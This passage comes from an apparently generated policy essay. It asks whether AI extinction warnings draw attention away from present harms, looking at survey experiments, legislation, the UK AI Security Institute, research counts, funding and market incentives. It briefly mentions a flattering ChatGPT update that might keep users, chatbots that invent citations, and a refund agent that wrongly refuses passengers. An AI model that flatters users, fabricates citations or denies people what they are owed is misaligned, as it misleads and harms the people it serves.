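| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Researchers usually treat a *p* value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their *p* values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of 69 tests would pass that threshold by luck even if none of the effects existed.

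The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. Only one result fits the distraction claim, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment that narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment. The unadjusted *p* value there (0.45) implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a small fall remains possible but one of 0.42 looks unlikely.

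This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. But reading five headlines in one sitting doesn't closely replicate months of news. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between them. Most critics are complaining about ministers, regulators and funders, and a survey of the public can't show how those people behave.

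### What people read and search for

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, try to test the claim about institutions. They are mostly philosophers, though Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. They divide the claim into four supposed effects of extinction talk:

- It increases hype and investment.
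- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

For each one, they ask whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT led to both the investment and the warnings. They add that executives already had power over policy, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

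The comparison with tobacco is less reassuring than it seems, because AI companies, unlike cigarette makers, can point to a more frightening future product. A company can talk about superintelligence while selling a chatbot that invents citations. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this strategy would be risky, since frightened politicians might regulate the chatbot too.

An analysis of Google searches found that interest in AI ethics and its main organisations held steady or grew after extinction entered the news in spring 2023, with the possible exception of interest in copyright. Interest in AI generally was rising at the time, so the searches can't show how much faster interest in ethics might have grown without the warnings. Searches also measure what readers looked for, which may differ from what editors chose to publish.

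Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about discrimination may want developers to remove biased material from training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider a waste of time.

### What legislators do

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that politicians still attend to present harms. They also point to President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so it is weak evidence about current American policy.

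The calls to slow AI development in September 2026 did not stop Newsom from signing the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September, 22 days after Coxon resigned. There is no sign that they helped the bill either. A simpler explanation is that it was narrower than the one he had vetoed in 2025. In Washington, Senator Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. A pause would do little for a rejected job applicant, but his promise doesn't mean that Congress would otherwise have passed a law on hiring software.

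The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems before the September warnings, and it blamed late standards and the burden on companies. This was the largest recent setback for laws on present harms, and it suggests that business lobbying may be a bigger threat to enforcing those requirements than talk of extinction.

The distraction claim fits international summits better. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted those harms into 14 categories, many of which involve damage already happening. By contrast, it says, Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and a parallel G7 process gave priority to speculative catastrophes. Three of the British summit's four discussions of risk concerned misuse, sudden advances in capability or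 loss of control, and only one concerned rights, fairness and democracy.

The agenda was plainly lopsided. Swoboda and colleagues think this is normal for an international meeting, and note that climate summits spend more time on global warming than on lost habitats. The comparison works for bias in one country's courts, but less well for chatbots that a few American companies sell all over the world, since Kenya's government can't easily make those companies test their products in Swahili.

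According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, policymakers at the Paris summit in February 2025 moved away from earlier summits' emphasis on existential risk. If extinction warnings had been the main obstacle to action on present harms, that action should have become easier afterwards.

### The British institute that stopped working on bias

A change in Britain days later looks at first like the clearest case of narrowing. The government had set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons,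 attack computers, commit fraud and produce images of child sexual abuse.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute interpreted the change as a turn towards defence and national security in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*.

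Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the announcement removed a subject the institute had barely covered. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on checking AI systems. This division of labour is reasonable if both halves have enough staff and money, but the letter gives no budget for either.

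Even if bias lost priority, extinction warnings probably weren't the main reason. Fraud and child abuse images are present harms, and the government was promoting economic growth and national security. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's language with other calls at the time to stop being risk-averse about AI. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned against catastrophic risk, also objected to a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It would be odd for the group to object if people like its members had caused the narrowing. However, Kyle's letter did warn that danger might come from the models themselves, so the institute's remit still included loss of control but no longer included bias.

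Companies have made a similar choice in the safety frameworks that define when a model's dangerous abilities should trigger extra precautions. Silva and Oduro (2026) point out in *Whose Safety?* that these frameworks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and seldom set any threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA is an exception. Its framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee. Other companies could do the same without weakening their precautions against biological weapons, so a shortage of resources is unlikely to explain the omission.

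### What researchers publish

Silva and Oduro also measured research, using a language model to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract. The papers were accepted at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. They counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as "safety", and work on harms to people, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, as "ethics". The table gives their counts for 2020 and 2025. The remainder and some of the percentages are calculated from their totals.

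| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Everything else | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers, but the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled and their share of all papers rose slightly, so safety's gain in share came from the rest of machine learning. The critics have more support at the seven conferences that don't specialise in ethics, where ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025 while safety reached 6.4%. Some researchers who would once have studied fairness may now study safety, though the counts don't track individual researchers.

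Very little of this safety research is about extinction. Interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and alignment training make up 72% of it. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers mainly concern deception, biological risk, controlling untrustworthy models or testing for dangerous abilities, while 205 papers concern quality-of-service gaps. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, worries that treating AI safety as mainly about extinction sidelines engineers who already know how to make systems safe. At these conferences, at least, extinction is much less prominent in the research than in the public argument. Work on extinction may be more common in company reports and online forums, which Silva and Oduro didn't count.

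They complain instead that safety research rarely considers who gets hurt. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. None of the safety papers names Black communities. They acknowledge that this gap comes partly from their definitions, which put most work on social bias under ethics. But they also found studies in which safety measures themselves caused harm. For example, filters meant to remove toxic language have worked against people who write African American English. In such cases the problem is that someone building a filter didn't check whom it would silence, not that fairness work lacked money.

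### Where the money goes

Comparing funding would be the most direct test of whether extinction warnings draw effort away from present problems, but the public figures are too incomplete to settle it. In November 2023, half a year after the extinction statement, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work focused largely on AI's present effects, but set no timetable. Current AI, the foundation launched in Paris, began with pledges of $400 million. On the other side, the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announces grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping control of very capable systems.

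These figures can't be ranked against each other, and none of them is a sum spent in a given year. The philanthropies stated an intention, Current AI's backers made pledges for open data and tools as well as access, and the British figure is the maximum for a single grant. The philanthropies' promise is evidence against the most extreme version of the distraction claim, that extinction talk leaves nothing for anyone else, but it is three years old.

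AI companies probably spend the largest sums, but the categories of their spending overlap. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions is improving a product, making it more reliable and perhaps reducing the risk of losing control of a later model, so her salary could be counted under any of those headings. A useful comparison would cover money actually spent in the same year, include staff and computing, and list shared work separately. It would also need figures from several years, since a large gap between two budgets doesn't show that one grew at the other's expense.

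### When customers pay for reliability

The opposite claim is that present problems will get fixed without campaigners or public money, because people prefer products that work. This is often true of reliability. A programmer whose coding assistant keeps breaking her software loses her own time, notices quickly and can try a competitor. The people in Anthropic's survey who complained most often about unreliability were existing users, whom a company wants to keep.

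The market incentive to fix an AI system's mistakes weakens when the person who chooses the system doesn't suffer from them. If an airline uses an agent to handle refunds and the agent pays out too much, the airline will soon notice. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds, the airline saves money at passengers' expense. Some passengers will complain, but others will assume the refusal was correct.

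Customers also need to know which product is more reliable, and advertised accuracy scores don't show this. A developer that spends a year making its agent more consistent may gain few sales if buyers can't see the difference. Independent tests like Princeton's can reveal it, but because they benefit every buyer, no single buyer has much reason to pay for them.

The market sometimes rewards flaws in AI products. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update within days, but a milder version might have kept users longer and been good for business.

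### When the injured person isn't the customer

Companies fix some unfair products quickly. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased images of people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues use this example to show that companies care about present harms that damage their brand. But anyone could see those images and post them online, whereas a rejected job applicant can't tell from the rejection whether the system that screened them was unfair.

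Domínguez Hernández and colleagues imagine a company that discovers racial bias in its software for screening applicants. Legislators and campaigners would worry about the applicants' rights, while the company would be more likely to worry about its reputation. Both concerns lead to the same repair if a newspaper is about to learn of the bias, but they may not if nobody outside the company knows about it.

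Suppose a shop's face-recognition system wrongly identifies 100 innocent people a year as thieves, and each of them would have paid £500 to avoid the experience. The harm comes to £50,000. The shop loses only £5,000 in sales, and a better system would cost it £20,000. The better system is worth more than it costs, but the shop has no commercial reason to buy it.

A law that made the shop pay each victim £500 could change this. The repair would be cheaper than doing nothing only if the shop expected more than 30 claims a year. If only 20 of the 100 people knew their rights and had time to claim, the shop would pay them and keep the faulty system.

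Even paying customers can have too little influence if they belong to a small group. If speakers of African American Vernacular English made up 5% of a shop's customers, the 11-point gap from the online-shopping experiment would lower the shop's overall success rate by only about half a point. A manager watching the average could easily miss that drop, or decide that fixing it wasn't worth the cost.

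### When there are too few customers, or they are too poor

Companies want more users, so the market improves access. But OpenAI's newer tokenizer made Hindi much cheaper to process, but not Santali. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, many of whom may eventually pay for a product or see advertisements in it, while Santali has several million, many of them poor.

Collecting text and hiring testers costs a company about as much for a language with few users as for one with many. If that work cost $2 million and each new user brought in $1 of profit a year, a language with 10 million new users would repay it in under three months, while one with 100,000 would take 20 years. A company could therefore neglect the smaller language without disliking its speakers. The improvement might be very valuable to a Santali-speaking student, but the company's revenue depends on how much she can pay.

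Cheaper technology may eventually make it profitable to support small languages, and volunteers can adapt open models. Public money can bring that support sooner, as India's subsidy to Sarvam did for Santali. Similarly, disabled users often depend on rules, because a developer may add labels for screen readers only when a law or a large public contract requires them.

### Whether catastrophe is more neglected

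People who put catastrophe first can accept all this and still argue that extinction risk is the worse market failure. A customer who pays more for a careful developer's model gets no more protection than her neighbour who buys the cheapest one, because an escaped system would threaten both. Each therefore has a reason to let the other pay, and competition between developers adds to the problem.

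Developers have some reason to prevent smaller disasters, as OpenAI's costly response to the Hugging Face break-in shows. But their incentive extends only to damage that hurts the company through lost sales, lawsuits or new laws, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic that its model helped someone start.

A foundation that took the market argument seriously would therefore leave ordinary improvements in coding assistants to the companies that sell them. It might pay for alignment research, because no customer will. It would have the same reason to pay for legal help for people wrongly accused because of software errors, tests with speakers of minority dialects, and datasets in languages like Santali. How much to give each would still depend on the size of the harms and what the money could achieve.
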